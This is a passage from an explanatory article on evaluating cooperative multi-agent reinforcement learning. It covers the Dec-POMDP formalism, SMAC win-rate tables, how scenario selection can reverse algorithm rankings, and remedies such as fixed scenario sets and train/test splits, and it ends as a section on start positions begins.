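# Evaluating cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: scenario choice, start positions and reproducibility

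## What a cooperative benchmark measures

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning that trains several agents to pursue a shared goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward over time. In cooperative MARL, the whole team shares a single reward. Warehouse robots and self-driving cars are the usual motivating examples, though most of the research uses games and small simulations.

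Researchers compare MARL algorithms on benchmarks, public collections of fixed tasks, or scenarios. For years cooperative MARL had no standard benchmark. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC), Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) complained that most papers relied on one-off toy problems, and offered a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II. SMAC became perhaps the most popular benchmark in the field. A typical paper now shows a new algorithm winning more of these battles than an old one. The conclusions a reader can draw from that depend first on the problem the battles pose.

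### The formal problem

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. With every part that matters for evaluation written out, it is a tuple

$$\langle n, S, A, T, R, \Omega, O, \gamma, \mu \rangle$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents and $S$ is the set of states, where a state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. At each time step, all agents simultaneously choose an action from $A$. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $R$ gives the single reward that the team receives. Agents may not see the whole state. Instead, each receives an observation from $\Omega$, and $O$ gives the probability of each observation. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The initial-state distribution $\mu$ gives the probability that an episode (one play from start to finish) begins in each state.

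Each agent $i$ has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the history of its own observations and actions. The joint policy $\pi$ collects these, and the aim is to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode of $H$ steps:

$$J_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \mu}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right] = \sum_{s \in S} \mu(s)\, V^\pi(s)$$

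The objective is an average of $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return of an episode that starts in $s$, over start states weighted by $\mu$. Suppose a scenario has two possible starts. Policy X has an expected return of 20 from the first and 4 from the second, while policy Y has 14 from either. X is better if every episode begins at the first start (20 to 14), but Y is better if the two starts are equally likely (14 to 12). Changing the start positions therefore changes the problem and may change the best policy, even when the map and rules stay the same.

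Papers differ in whether they state the initial state distribution $\mu$ explicitly. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, attaches an initial distribution to the set of states and defines the optimal joint policy as the best one starting from that distribution. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) lists $\mu$ as a separate element of the tuple. Samvelyan and colleagues leave it out. The omission does little harm in practice because the benchmark's code fixes a start distribution, but readers can easily forget that somebody chose it.

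Dec-POMDPs are very hard to solve in the worst case. An agent with a partial view may need a different action for every history, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length, and each teammate needs its own mapping from histories to actions. Amato explains that finding the optimal solution is NEXP-complete for finite problems (roughly, doubly exponential), whereas an ordinary fully observed decision process can be solved in polynomial time. Memoryless policies, which use only the current observation, are much easier to search through but can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. These results apply to Dec-POMDPs as a class, and a particular scenario can fit the definition and still be easy, for instance because the hidden information doesn't affect which action is best.

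### Training together, acting apart

Many of the algorithms in these comparisons use centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations. At execution, each agent must act on its own history alone. Amato knows of no formal definition of the idea, and he counts as centralised any information or coordination that is available during learning but not at execution. Two algorithms can therefore fit the description but use quite different amounts of extra information.

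Five algorithms recur. The first three learn Q-values, estimates of the return that follows from taking a given action in a given situation.

Independent Q-learning (IQL) gives each agent its own Q-function and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Because the teammates are also learning, that environment keeps changing, and the method is not guaranteed to converge.

Value decomposition networks (VDN) train the agents jointly and assume that the team's value is a sum of one term per agent, $Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. The agents can then maximise the total by each picking the action that maximises its own term.

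QMIX replaces the sum of the agents' values with a learned mixing network. The only restriction is that the total value must never fall when one agent's value rises, $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \geq 0$. The full state determines the network's weights during training, but the agents don't need it during execution.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show the benefit of QMIX's extra freedom. One agent first chooses between two payoff tables. In the first, every pair of actions gives a reward of 7. In the second, the reward is 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A sum of separate terms for each agent cannot reproduce these values. VDN estimated the value of the best cell at about 6.5, so it chose the first table and received 7. QMIX fitted the second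 table and received 8. However, QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

The other two algorithms build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update can move it. PPO also trains a value function, which reduces the noise in learning and is not used during execution. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two versions by the inputs to this function. Independent PPO (IPPO) uses only the agent's local observation, while multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) adds global information.

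### SMAC, and one battle in detail

A full game of StarCraft II involves running an economy as well as an army, but SMAC includes only the fighting. In each scenario, two armies fight each other. A separate learning agent controls each allied unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The battle ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

An agent receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type of each ally or enemy within nine units of distance. It sees no units beyond that range, so it cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a range of six. Medivacs heal allies instead of attacking. Depending on the scenario, an agent has between 7 and 70 actions.

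By default, the team earns points equal to the damage it deals, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, and the environment scales these so that the best possible total is about 20. A sparse alternative gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each unit starts every episode in the same place. Rashid and colleagues name two sources of randomness, the enemy's behaviour and the wait between shots.

The original study covered 14 scenarios. The win rates below are the percentages it reported. Each is the highest median across training runs within the last 250,000 steps.

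| Scenario | Allies | Enemies | Grading in 2019 | IQL | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | Easy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | Easy | 75 | 97 | 99 |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | Easy | 10 | 84 | 97 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | Easy | 21 | 91 | 97 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | Easy | 34 | 97 | 97 |
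| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | Hard | 7 | 21 | 58 |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | Hard | 99 | 94 | 85 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | Hard | 49 | 70 | 70 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | Hard | 45 | 91 | 87 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | Super hard | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 3 |
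| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | Super hard | 0 | 1 | 69 |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight at close quarters and win if the two sides simply trade blows. The scripted AI starts the battle by ordering all the Zealots to attack. An agent first sees a Zealot at a distance of nine but can't shoot it until it is within six. If the agent stands still while its weapon recharges, the Zealots reach it, so it has to fire, back away and fire again, which players call kiting. The team has to keep this up for at least 100 time steps, killing the Zealots one after another, and gets the bonus for winning only at the end. A hand-written rule that has the whole team attack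 the nearest enemy until it dies wins 90 per cent of battles on 2s3z but none on 3s_vs_5z.

Samvelyan and colleagues also ran QMIX with and without a memory of earlier steps. The memory was unnecessary on 3s5z but crucial for learning to kite on 3s_vs_5z. A plausible reason is that the weapon's recharge time appears in the central state but not in the agents' observations, so an agent has to remember when it last fired.

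The same battle shows why win rate and return can diverge. In the standard game, a Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Ignoring shield regeneration, a victory earns 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for the win, for a total of 1,000, which is scaled to 20. A team that always kills four Zealots and then dies earns 640 points, or about 13 after scaling, but has a win rate of zero.

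Six other benchmarks come up repeatedly. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes the first three, and *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) describes the others.

- The Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE) are navigation tasks in a flat world with simple physics, some of which need communication.
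- Level-Based Foraging scatters food over a grid, and agents can pick up an item only if their combined levels match or exceed its level.
- In Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots with a 3 × 3 view fetch and deliver shelves, and earn nothing until a delivery is complete.
- Overcooked is a cooking game in which every player sees everything; researchers often use it to study how AI works with people.
- Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.
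- SMAX recreates SMAC-style battles without the StarCraft engine and runs far faster.

SMAC also has a successor, SMACv2, with random teams and start positions.

### Four claims behind one number

Suppose a paper reports that a new algorithm wins 90 per cent of battles in one scenario and an old algorithm wins 80 per cent. Readers can interpret this result in at least four ways, each a stronger claim than the last.

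The weakest claim a benchmark result can support is that one trained policy wins one scenario. The evidence is a sample of evaluation episodes played by a single set of network weights, with learning and exploration switched off. SMAC's convention is 32 episodes, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a policy whose true win rate is 50%. The claim also covers only the start states in the sample. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a test case as a single initial state. The policy plays one episode from that state and fails if its return is below a threshold derived from ordinary validation episodes. By that definition, a scenario with a fixed start has only one test case, however many times the researcher replays it.

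The next claim is that the algorithm tends to produce winning policies on this scenario. This claim is about a training procedure, so the unit of evidence is the training run, and ten thousand more battles with the same trained team would add nothing. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, Yu and colleagues report that one version of MAPPO had a median win rate of 84 per cent over six runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Since no run can exceed 100 per cent, a spread that wide means at least one run finished far below the median. Somebody who had trained only once could have concluded either that the algorithm works well on this scenario or that it works poorly. The claim also depends on the code, training budget and settings that the researchers chose.

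A paper that claims its algorithm is better across the benchmark needs to test every scenario, or a selection fixed before the results came in, tune both algorithms comparably, and state its rule for combining the scores. The choice of scenarios makes a large difference in the 2019 results. Averaged over all 14 scenarios, QMIX's win rate is about 65 per cent and VDN's is about 53. Nearly all of that gap comes from 2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2. On the other eleven scenarios the averages are 67 and 66, and on bane_vs_bane plain IQL beats them both. The full table supports the claim that QMIX is better than VDN on SMAC, but the claim would have been hard to defend from many subsets of the scenarios.

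Most readers care about the strongest claim, that the algorithm is better at cooperation in general, but a table of win rates supports this claim least. Supporting it requires benchmarks that pose different kinds of coordination problem, and separate evidence that success on them depends on coordination. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gave early reason to doubt that success on SMAC does. It found that IPPO, in which each agent estimates only its own local value function, could match or beat the leading joint-learning methods there. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) separates three things a scenario may demand: use of history, flow of private information between agents, and coordination itself. A high score on a scenario that demands only one of these is no evidence about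 the other two.

Teams can also succeed by convention, an arbitrary agreement that forms because the agents trained together. In a case study, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) describes co-trained agents that settled on conventions grounded in neither their observations nor their memory. Such agents may do well together but badly with unfamiliar partners. Testing for this requires pairing them with partners they didn't train with, a setting called zero-shot coordination. Rutherford and colleagues recommend a separate minimum set of environments for this setting, consisting of two-player Hanabi and five Overcooked layouts.

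Algorithms with equal scores can also differ in how well their agents work together. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a task-allocation testbed in which two agents that pick the same job collide, and the one further away loses a turn. Among 121 pairs of algorithms with mean returns within 1 per cent of each other, 38 differed at least twofold in turns lost this way and 31 in the number of conflicts. Conflicts probably matter little in that task, since penalising them in training cut one algorithm's conflict rate by 22 per cent but changed its task return by less than 0.4 per cent. But a claim about cooperation in general also covers tasks in which a lost turn reduces return much more.

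A measure of smooth teamwork cannot replace the score. On one Multi-Robot Warehouse scenario, Cardei and colleagues found that MAPPO's robots almost never blocked each other, with 0.16 per cent of movements cancelled against 2.3 per cent for IPPO. But MAPPO's robots delivered only 0.12 shelves per episode, against 2.7 for IPPO.

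## Choosing the scenarios

SMAC contains more battles than most researchers can run, so they pick a handful. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evaluations in 75 papers on cooperative MARL from 2016 to 2022. SMAC appeared in 37 of the papers and MPE in 33. Many papers used only one benchmark, and the field tends to accept this because SMAC and MPE each offer plenty of scenarios. But researchers have never agreed on which scenarios to run. Someone could run a dozen and publish only the six where the new algorithm does best, and readers could not tell from the results that the others had been left out.

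### Six scenarios out of fourteen

To find out how much the choice of scenarios can matter, Gorsane and colleagues re-examined the raw data that Samvelyan and colleagues released with SMAC. The data cover 14 scenarios, with five training runs per scenario for IQL, VDN, QMIX and COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). COMA evaluates an agent's action by comparing it with the other actions that agent could have taken.

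On all 14 scenarios, the reanalysis agreed with the original study. QMIX beat the other three algorithms in final performance and sample efficiency, meaning how much an algorithm improves with a given amount of experience.

Gorsane and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the same training runs, using only six of the 14 scenarios: corridor, bane_vs_bane, 6h_vs_8z, 2s_vs_1sc, 5m_vs_6m and 3s_vs_5z. They describe these as two easy, two medium and two hard scenarios. That spread is common in the literature, and six is a reasonable number by the standards of earlier papers. On this subset, QMIX no longer beat VDN, and VDN looked more sample-efficient.

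In the 2019 results, nearly all of QMIX's lead over VDN comes from 2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2, which the six-scenario subset leaves out. The subset keeps bane_vs_bane and 3s_vs_5z, the only two scenarios on which VDN did better. Averaged over the six scenarios, VDN's win rate is 59 per cent and QMIX's is 58 per cent.

Promising to balance the difficulty levels wouldn't have prevented this. In 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues graded one of the six as easy, three as hard and two as super hard, so Gorsane and colleagues must have used a different grading. Even under the 2019 grading, there are 600 ways to choose two scenarios from each level.

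Without restrictions, there are 3,003 ways to draw six scenarios from 14. VDN has a higher average 2019 win rate than QMIX in 107 of them, or about one in 28. All 107 leave out QMIX's three best scenarios. A researcher who drew six at random would therefore rarely have named the wrong leader, but one looking for six that favoured VDN would have found them easily. Gorsane and colleagues showed that a misleading subset exists and looks ordinary, but not that anybody had published one on purpose. QMIX's overall lead over VDN was also large, and a smaller lead would usually be easier to overturn.

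Single-agent evaluations have the same problem. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) compared DQN, the algorithm that first made deep reinforcement learning famous, with Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to it. The comparison used Atari games, with five runs per game, and the ranking of the two algorithms changed dramatically with the subset of games.

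### How an average changes sides

A constructed example shows the mechanism. The win rates below are invented.

| Scenario | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | +2 |
| 3 | 95 | 96 | −1 |
| 4 | 90 | 70 | +20 |
| 5 | 40 | 55 | −15 |
| 6 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Mean of all six | 72.5 | 74.8 | −2.3 |
| Mean of the first four | 96.3 | 91.0 | +5.3 |

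B leads over all six scenarios, but A leads if only the first four are counted. A researcher could have an innocent reason for stopping at four. Scenarios 5 and 6 are the hardest and probably take the longest to train, and neither algorithm does well on them. Dropping scenario 6 alone also puts A ahead, by 85.0 to 83.8.

In symbols, if $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two win rates on scenario $k$, the reported gap over a chosen set $K$ is

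$$D_K = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}(A_k - B_k)$$

The choice of $K$ can determine whether A or B comes out ahead if each algorithm is ahead on at least one scenario, but not if A is ahead on all of them. Readers can tell which case applies if the paper reports a win rate for each scenario, but not if it reports only an average. Either way, they can't see the results of scenarios that the researcher ran and left out.

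Both averages in the example are correct. A has the better average on the first four tasks, and B has the better average on all six, weighted equally. It would be a mistake to call either one "better on the benchmark" without explaining why those scenarios, in those proportions, represent the benchmark.

### Ceilings, floors and the saturation of SMAC

The first three scenarios in the example contribute almost nothing to the result, because both algorithms win nearly every battle. This is called a ceiling effect. A win rate can't go above 100 per cent, so a scenario that both algorithms have mastered can't show which is better, even if one would do far better against a slightly stronger enemy. A floor effect is the same problem when both algorithms lose nearly every battle.

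In 2019, some scenarios were already too easy or too hard to distinguish QMIX from VDN. The two algorithms finished within three points of each other on seven of the 14 scenarios. Both scored 97 per cent or more on three of these (2s_vs_1sc, 2s3z and 10m_vs_11m) and 3 per cent or less on another three (3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and corridor). Only the tie on 5m_vs_6m, at 70 per cent each, left room for the algorithms to differ.

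Scenarios that both algorithms always win or always lose also shrink the average gap between them. If the researcher in the constructed example added six more scenarios that both always win, B's lead would fall from 2.3 points to 1.2, even though the results on the original six would be the same.

The SMAC scenarios in which early algorithms won few or no battles didn't stay that hard for long. Gorsane and colleagues looked up the best win rate reported each year for each of the 14 most popular scenarios. By 2021 most were at or close to 100 per cent, and the few exceptions were at around 80 to 90 per cent. They asked how far the field had already overfitted to SMAC by producing algorithms that suit these battles and little else.

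The best published result is a generous measure, though, because it favours lucky runs, long training and whichever version of the software was easiest. Jo, Lee and Han (2026), in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested 5m_vs_6m and the five scenarios that the 2019 study graded super hard, with five random seeds each. Their algorithm, S2Q, keeps track of several good joint actions so that it can switch when its estimate of the best one changes. It won 73.4 per cent of battles on average, and QMIX won 43.9 per cent. In 2019 QMIX had averaged about 32 per cent on the same six scenarios, by a slightly different measure. These scenarios still separate algorithms under the conditions that Jo and colleagues used, even if someone has nearly mastered each of them.

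The choice of scenarios also affects the size of the gap. S2Q leads QMIX by 29 points on six scenarios where QMIX has a lot of room to improve. If the two algorithms tied on the other eight of the original 14 scenarios, the overall lead would be under 13 points. Hard scenarios are a sensible place to look for a difference, but the 29-point lead applies only to those six, not to SMAC as a whole.

In *MARPO*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) chose six scenarios to cover a range of difficulty, but win rates reached the ceiling in half of them. The scenarios come from SMAC-Hard, a variant of SMAC in which the enemy switches between several scripts. Their algorithm modifies MAPPO to also use what happens after an action when updating the policy. The win rates are averages over the last 2 million of 10 million training steps.

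| SMAC-Hard scenario | MAPPO | MARPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 85.2 | 94.8 |
| 3s5z | 71.0 | 87.2 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 53.0 | 74.3 |

Both algorithms average 98.1 per cent on the first three scenarios, but MARPO leads by nearly 16 points on the last three. Its average lead over all six is about 8 points, which is not typical of either group. A different researcher could have picked six scenarios from the same benchmark and reported no improvement, or an improvement twice as large.

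### Leaving SMAC

An algorithm that does well in SMAC battles may not do well at other tasks. In SMAC, agents have to survive attacks and kill opponents. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, argue that these skills matter little in tasks such as warehouse work or search and rescue, which depend more on exploring together and acting at the right moment. They ran 11 algorithms on fully cooperative tasks, which have no opponent.

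Several of the 11 algorithms had reached the top of the rankings on SMAC or Google Research Football, a football simulator. Four of them add an artificial reward during training to make the agents explore. EMC rewards curiosity, MASER sets the agents subgoals, EOI encourages each agent to behave distinctively, and CDS encourages diversity while making the agents share useful experience. The more standard algorithms included QMIX, MAPPO and MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO.

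The table gives mean returns for six of the algorithms on one scenario from each of five benchmarks. Higher is better, and returns are comparable only within a row. In Pressure Plate, agents have to stand on plates to open doors for their teammates. In Cooperative Pong, two agents with differently shaped paddles keep a ball in play, and they see the game as images.

| Scenario | QMIX | MAPPO | MAA2C | CDS | EMC | MASER |
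|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging, 7 agents, 30 × 30 grid | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multi-Robot Warehouse, tiny, 4 agents, hard | 0.0 | 17.1 | 6.9 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 0 | 280 | 287 | 187 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure Plate, 4 agents | −211 | −136 | −282 | −1,926 | −4,518 | −88 |
| Cooperative Pong | 200 | 13 | 0 | 197 | 197 | 104 |

Somebody who tested only on Cooperative Pong would conclude that QMIX is far better than MAPPO, but on the foraging, warehouse or kitchen task alone they would conclude the opposite. Across all their experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues found QPLEX (a more flexible descendant of QMIX), MAPPO, MAA2C and CDS the most consistent. EMC, MASER and EOI did badly on most benchmarks, including tasks with rare rewards, where extra exploration should help most. MASER had the best score of all 11 algorithms on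 Pressure Plate with four agents, but with six agents it scored −5,257 against MAPPO's −494.

Small changes within a benchmark could matter as much as switching benchmarks. On a foraging task with three agents and two items of food, QMIX scored 0.94 on an 8 × 8 grid and 0.00 on a 9 × 9 grid. QPLEX scored 0.63 and 0.60, both plus or minus nearly 0.5. A paper that included only one of these grids would have ranked QMIX either second of the 11 algorithms, just behind MAA2C (on the smaller grid), or joint last (on the larger).

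Scenario choice can also mislead researchers about why an algorithm works. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded from their benchmark study that algorithms like QMIX need fairly frequent rewards to learn how to divide the team's value among the agents. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found several tasks with rare rewards on which QMIX or QPLEX learned good policies.

The poor results of the SMAC specialists need careful interpretation because Papadopoulos and colleagues did not tune the algorithms extensively for the new tasks. They used the settings that each algorithm's inventors had suggested for difficult tasks, or a software library's defaults, and report that preliminary tests showed no significant differences from tuning. Still, an algorithm may fail in a warehouse because its settings were adjusted to StarCraft. The results are therefore good evidence that success on SMAC doesn't carry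 over automatically, but weaker evidence that EMC or MASER could not be made to work.

#### Harder battles and a different game

Other researchers have responded to saturation by building new scenarios. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps StarCraft but introduces 12 scenarios based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military ruses. The maps are larger than SMAC's, units have more abilities, and a team can often win by destroying a particular building. In one scenario, 14 enemy units attack the team's undefended base while the team's seven Zealots are too far away to save it. The solution is to march on the enemy's base. The enemy units then turn back, and because they move at different speeds, they arrive in small groups that the Zealots can beat.

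Hong and colleagues ran 21 algorithms on HLSMAC with default settings. Nearly 80 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and scenario had a win rate of zero, and no algorithm won on four of the 12 scenarios. HLSMAC therefore leaves algorithms plenty of room to improve, but much of it is at present too hard to show which are better. A scenario that every algorithm always loses is as little use for ranking them as one that every algorithm always wins.

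Where the algorithms did win, the results depended heavily on the choice of scenario. Across all 12 scenarios, QMIX won an average of 14.5 per cent of battles and QPLEX 14.9 per cent. But on scenario sdjx, QPLEX won 86 per cent and QMIX none, while on wzsy, QMIX won 85 per cent and QPLEX none. Leaving out sdjx would make QMIX the clear winner overall, and leaving out wzsy would do the same for QPLEX.

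A high win rate also didn't mean that the agents had used the stratagem. In a scenario designed around a sneak attack by burrowing Zerglings, an algorithm called RIIT won 93 per cent of battles, but replays showed that it won without the sneak attack. In another, human experts trap the enemy by lowering and raising their supply depots once each, while the trained agents usually did so hundreds of times for no clear purpose. A scenario's name is therefore poor evidence of the skill it measures. "Testing what a scenario requires of the agents" covers ways to identify that skill.

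*COMRAD* (Nguyen, Zhekov and Tomilin, 2026) uses a different game, the first-person shooter Doom. Each agent sees a three-dimensional world from its own position and has to learn from images, which SMAC does not require. The scenarios require agents to take different roles, synchronise their actions or find their way around, and a generator varies the layout of each one. Nguyen and colleagues tested seven baselines and found the suite hard for current methods that use centralised training with decentralised execution. Learning from images also makes failures harder to interpret, because a team may lose through poor vision or poor cooperation.

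### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to have someone other than an algorithm's developers choose the scenarios it is tested on. Gorsane and colleagues want the designers of each benchmark to name a compulsory minimum set of scenarios, with exact instructions for configuring them. Some designers now publish rules of this kind. *CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which agents find paths through continuous space, along with a three-tier evaluation protocol.

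A compulsory set stops researchers from picking scenarios after seeing the results, and it makes results from different papers easier to compare. But its designers have to judge difficulty before anyone has much experience with the benchmark. Samvelyan and colleagues graded bane_vs_bane as hard and 3s5z as easy, yet plain IQL won 99 per cent of its battles on bane_vs_bane and 10 per cent on 3s5z. A compulsory set also saturates faster, because everybody develops algorithms against the same scenarios. The designers then have to revise it, and each revision breaks the comparison with older papers.

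Researchers can get much of the same protection by choosing their scenarios before they see any results for the new algorithm, and recording the list and their reasons. This takes almost no effort, but outsiders can verify it only if the list is public and dated. The main drawback is that some of the chosen scenarios will turn out to be too easy or too hard to show differences between algorithms.

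Trial runs with the baseline can weed those out, but they introduce a bias. If a researcher keeps the scenarios on which the baseline did badly, it will have been merely unlucky on some of them. The new algorithm will then appear to improve on it even if the two are equally good. Running the baseline again from new seeds removes the effect of bad luck. The researcher has still selected scenarios that are difficult for the baseline, though, and should say so in the conclusion.

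#### Separate scenarios for tuning and testing

Neither measure stops researchers from tuning an algorithm until it does well on the scenarios they will report. Whiteson and colleagues, whose work Gorsane and colleagues describe, raised this concern in 2011. They said an algorithm has overfitted to an environment if it does well there but poorly over the wider range of environments it is meant for. They proposed defining that range, then drawing one sample of environments from it for tuning and another for the final test.

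Castro recommends the same separation for Atari, where researchers once tuned on a small set of games and tested on others. This has become less common, and many now report results on the games they tuned on.

On SMAC, a researcher might use four scenarios to tune the learning rate, network size and other settings, then fix those settings and train from scratch on ten other scenarios. This tests whether the algorithm works on new problems without further tuning. A researcher might instead train a policy on some scenarios and run it on others without more training, which tests whether the trained team can handle new situations. A method could pass either test and fail the other, so researchers should report which one they ran.

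Two benchmarks from 2026 build the split into their design. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), in which teams fight each other in small arenas, has 52 hand-made maps. Policies train on 42 of them, researchers use five to choose between policies, and the last five are for testing only. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) addresses the problem that a change in score could be hard to interpret if the test layouts demand less cooperation than the training layouts, or a different kind. Its generator uses a solver to check that a layout is solvable and to certify how much cooperation it requires, so that separate training and test pools can share the same cooperative structure. This matters because agents tend to take an option that needs no cooperation whenever one is available.

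Splitting the scenarios leaves fewer for the comparison. SMAC has only 14, and they differ so much that the choice of split could decide which method wins. A public test set also becomes less useful over time. Even if every team follows the rule, the field as a whole tunes on the test maps when dozens of teams publish on the same five and build on whatever scored best. Drawing new scenarios for each test avoids this (see "Randomising starts, teams and opponents").

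#### Several benchmarks

Gorsane and colleagues also strongly recommend using more than one benchmark, and the results of Papadopoulos and colleagues show why. But training on several benchmarks can take a long time. In their experiments, training on a Multi-Robot Warehouse task took an average of 12 hours for MAPPO, nearly two days for QMIX and 19 days for EMC. On Overcooked, EMC took more than 13 days, and their table has no EMC results for two of the three kitchens. Researchers who compare slow algorithms on many benchmarks will be tempted to do fewer training runs, which makes each result less reliable.

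The selection problem also applies to studies that use several benchmarks, because a researcher can pick three favourable benchmarks from the dozens available as easily as six favourable scenarios. It helps to choose benchmarks that differ in stated ways, such as one with an opponent, one with rare rewards and one with image observations, and to name the kinds of task left out.

#### The case for a small fixed set

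Some researchers would object that testing so broadly is a poor use of a limited budget. SMAC is among the most expensive benchmarks in the field, so cost affects who can take part. Gorsane and colleagues favour tests of generalisation but take the objection seriously. They cite a warning from earlier work that constantly changing scenarios may make research less precise and progress harder to track. They also think that teaching teams of agents to generalise will probably take many years, and that in the meantime it can make sense to take smaller, more precise steps on a traditional fixed set.

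How far the reply succeeds depends on the claim that the researcher wants to make. Suppose the true gap between two algorithms varies from scenario to scenario with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and the measured gap varies between pairs of training runs on the same scenario with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If a researcher draws $m$ scenarios at random from a large pool and trains each algorithm $r$ times on each, the standard error of the average gap satisfies

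$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mr}$$

Suppose each algorithm has a budget of 60 training runs. This example uses 23 points for $\sigma_b$, which is about how much the gap between QMIX and VDN varied across the 2019 scenarios, and assumes that $\sigma_w$ is 20 points. Six scenarios with ten runs each give a standard error of 9.7 points, and 12 scenarios with five runs each give 7.1, so it is better to spread the runs over more scenarios when the claim is about the whole pool.

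If the claim is only about the scenarios in the experiment, the term with $\sigma_b$ drops out. The standard error of the average is then 2.6 points under either plan, but the smaller set gives a more precise result for each scenario, with a standard error of 6.3 points instead of 8.9. A small set is therefore a good choice for testing whether a change to QMIX helps the team to kite in 3s_vs_5z, but not for showing that the change makes QMIX better at cooperative tasks. Benchmark scenarios are not randomly sampled, so the formula probably understates the uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark.

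Castro defends benchmarks that most people regard as no longer useful, such as Atari games. These games are familiar to reviewers, varied, and easy to extend. Professional designers made them for people to enjoy, so they don't reflect any researcher's idea of what should be difficult for an algorithm. Castro thinks they are still useful for studying how and why algorithms behave as they do in each game, even if a higher average score no longer means much. SMAC shares some of these advantages, though researchers designed its battles to test learning algorithms.

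Castro also describes a compromise between breadth and computation. In 2023 Aitchison and colleagues used a statistical method to pick sets of five and ten Atari games that preserve the ranking of algorithms on the full collection as closely as possible. The same could be done for SMAC, where a good subset would presumably include scenarios like MMM2. The quality of such a subset depends on the algorithms used to choose it, and a new algorithm with unusual strengths might rank quite differently on the scenarios left out.

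## Fixing the start positions

After choosing scenarios, researchers have to decide where each episode begins. The simplest choice is a fixed start, in which the initial-state distribution $\mu$ puts all its probability on one state. SMAC comes close, because each unit has the same starting position in every battle.

### Why designers fix the start

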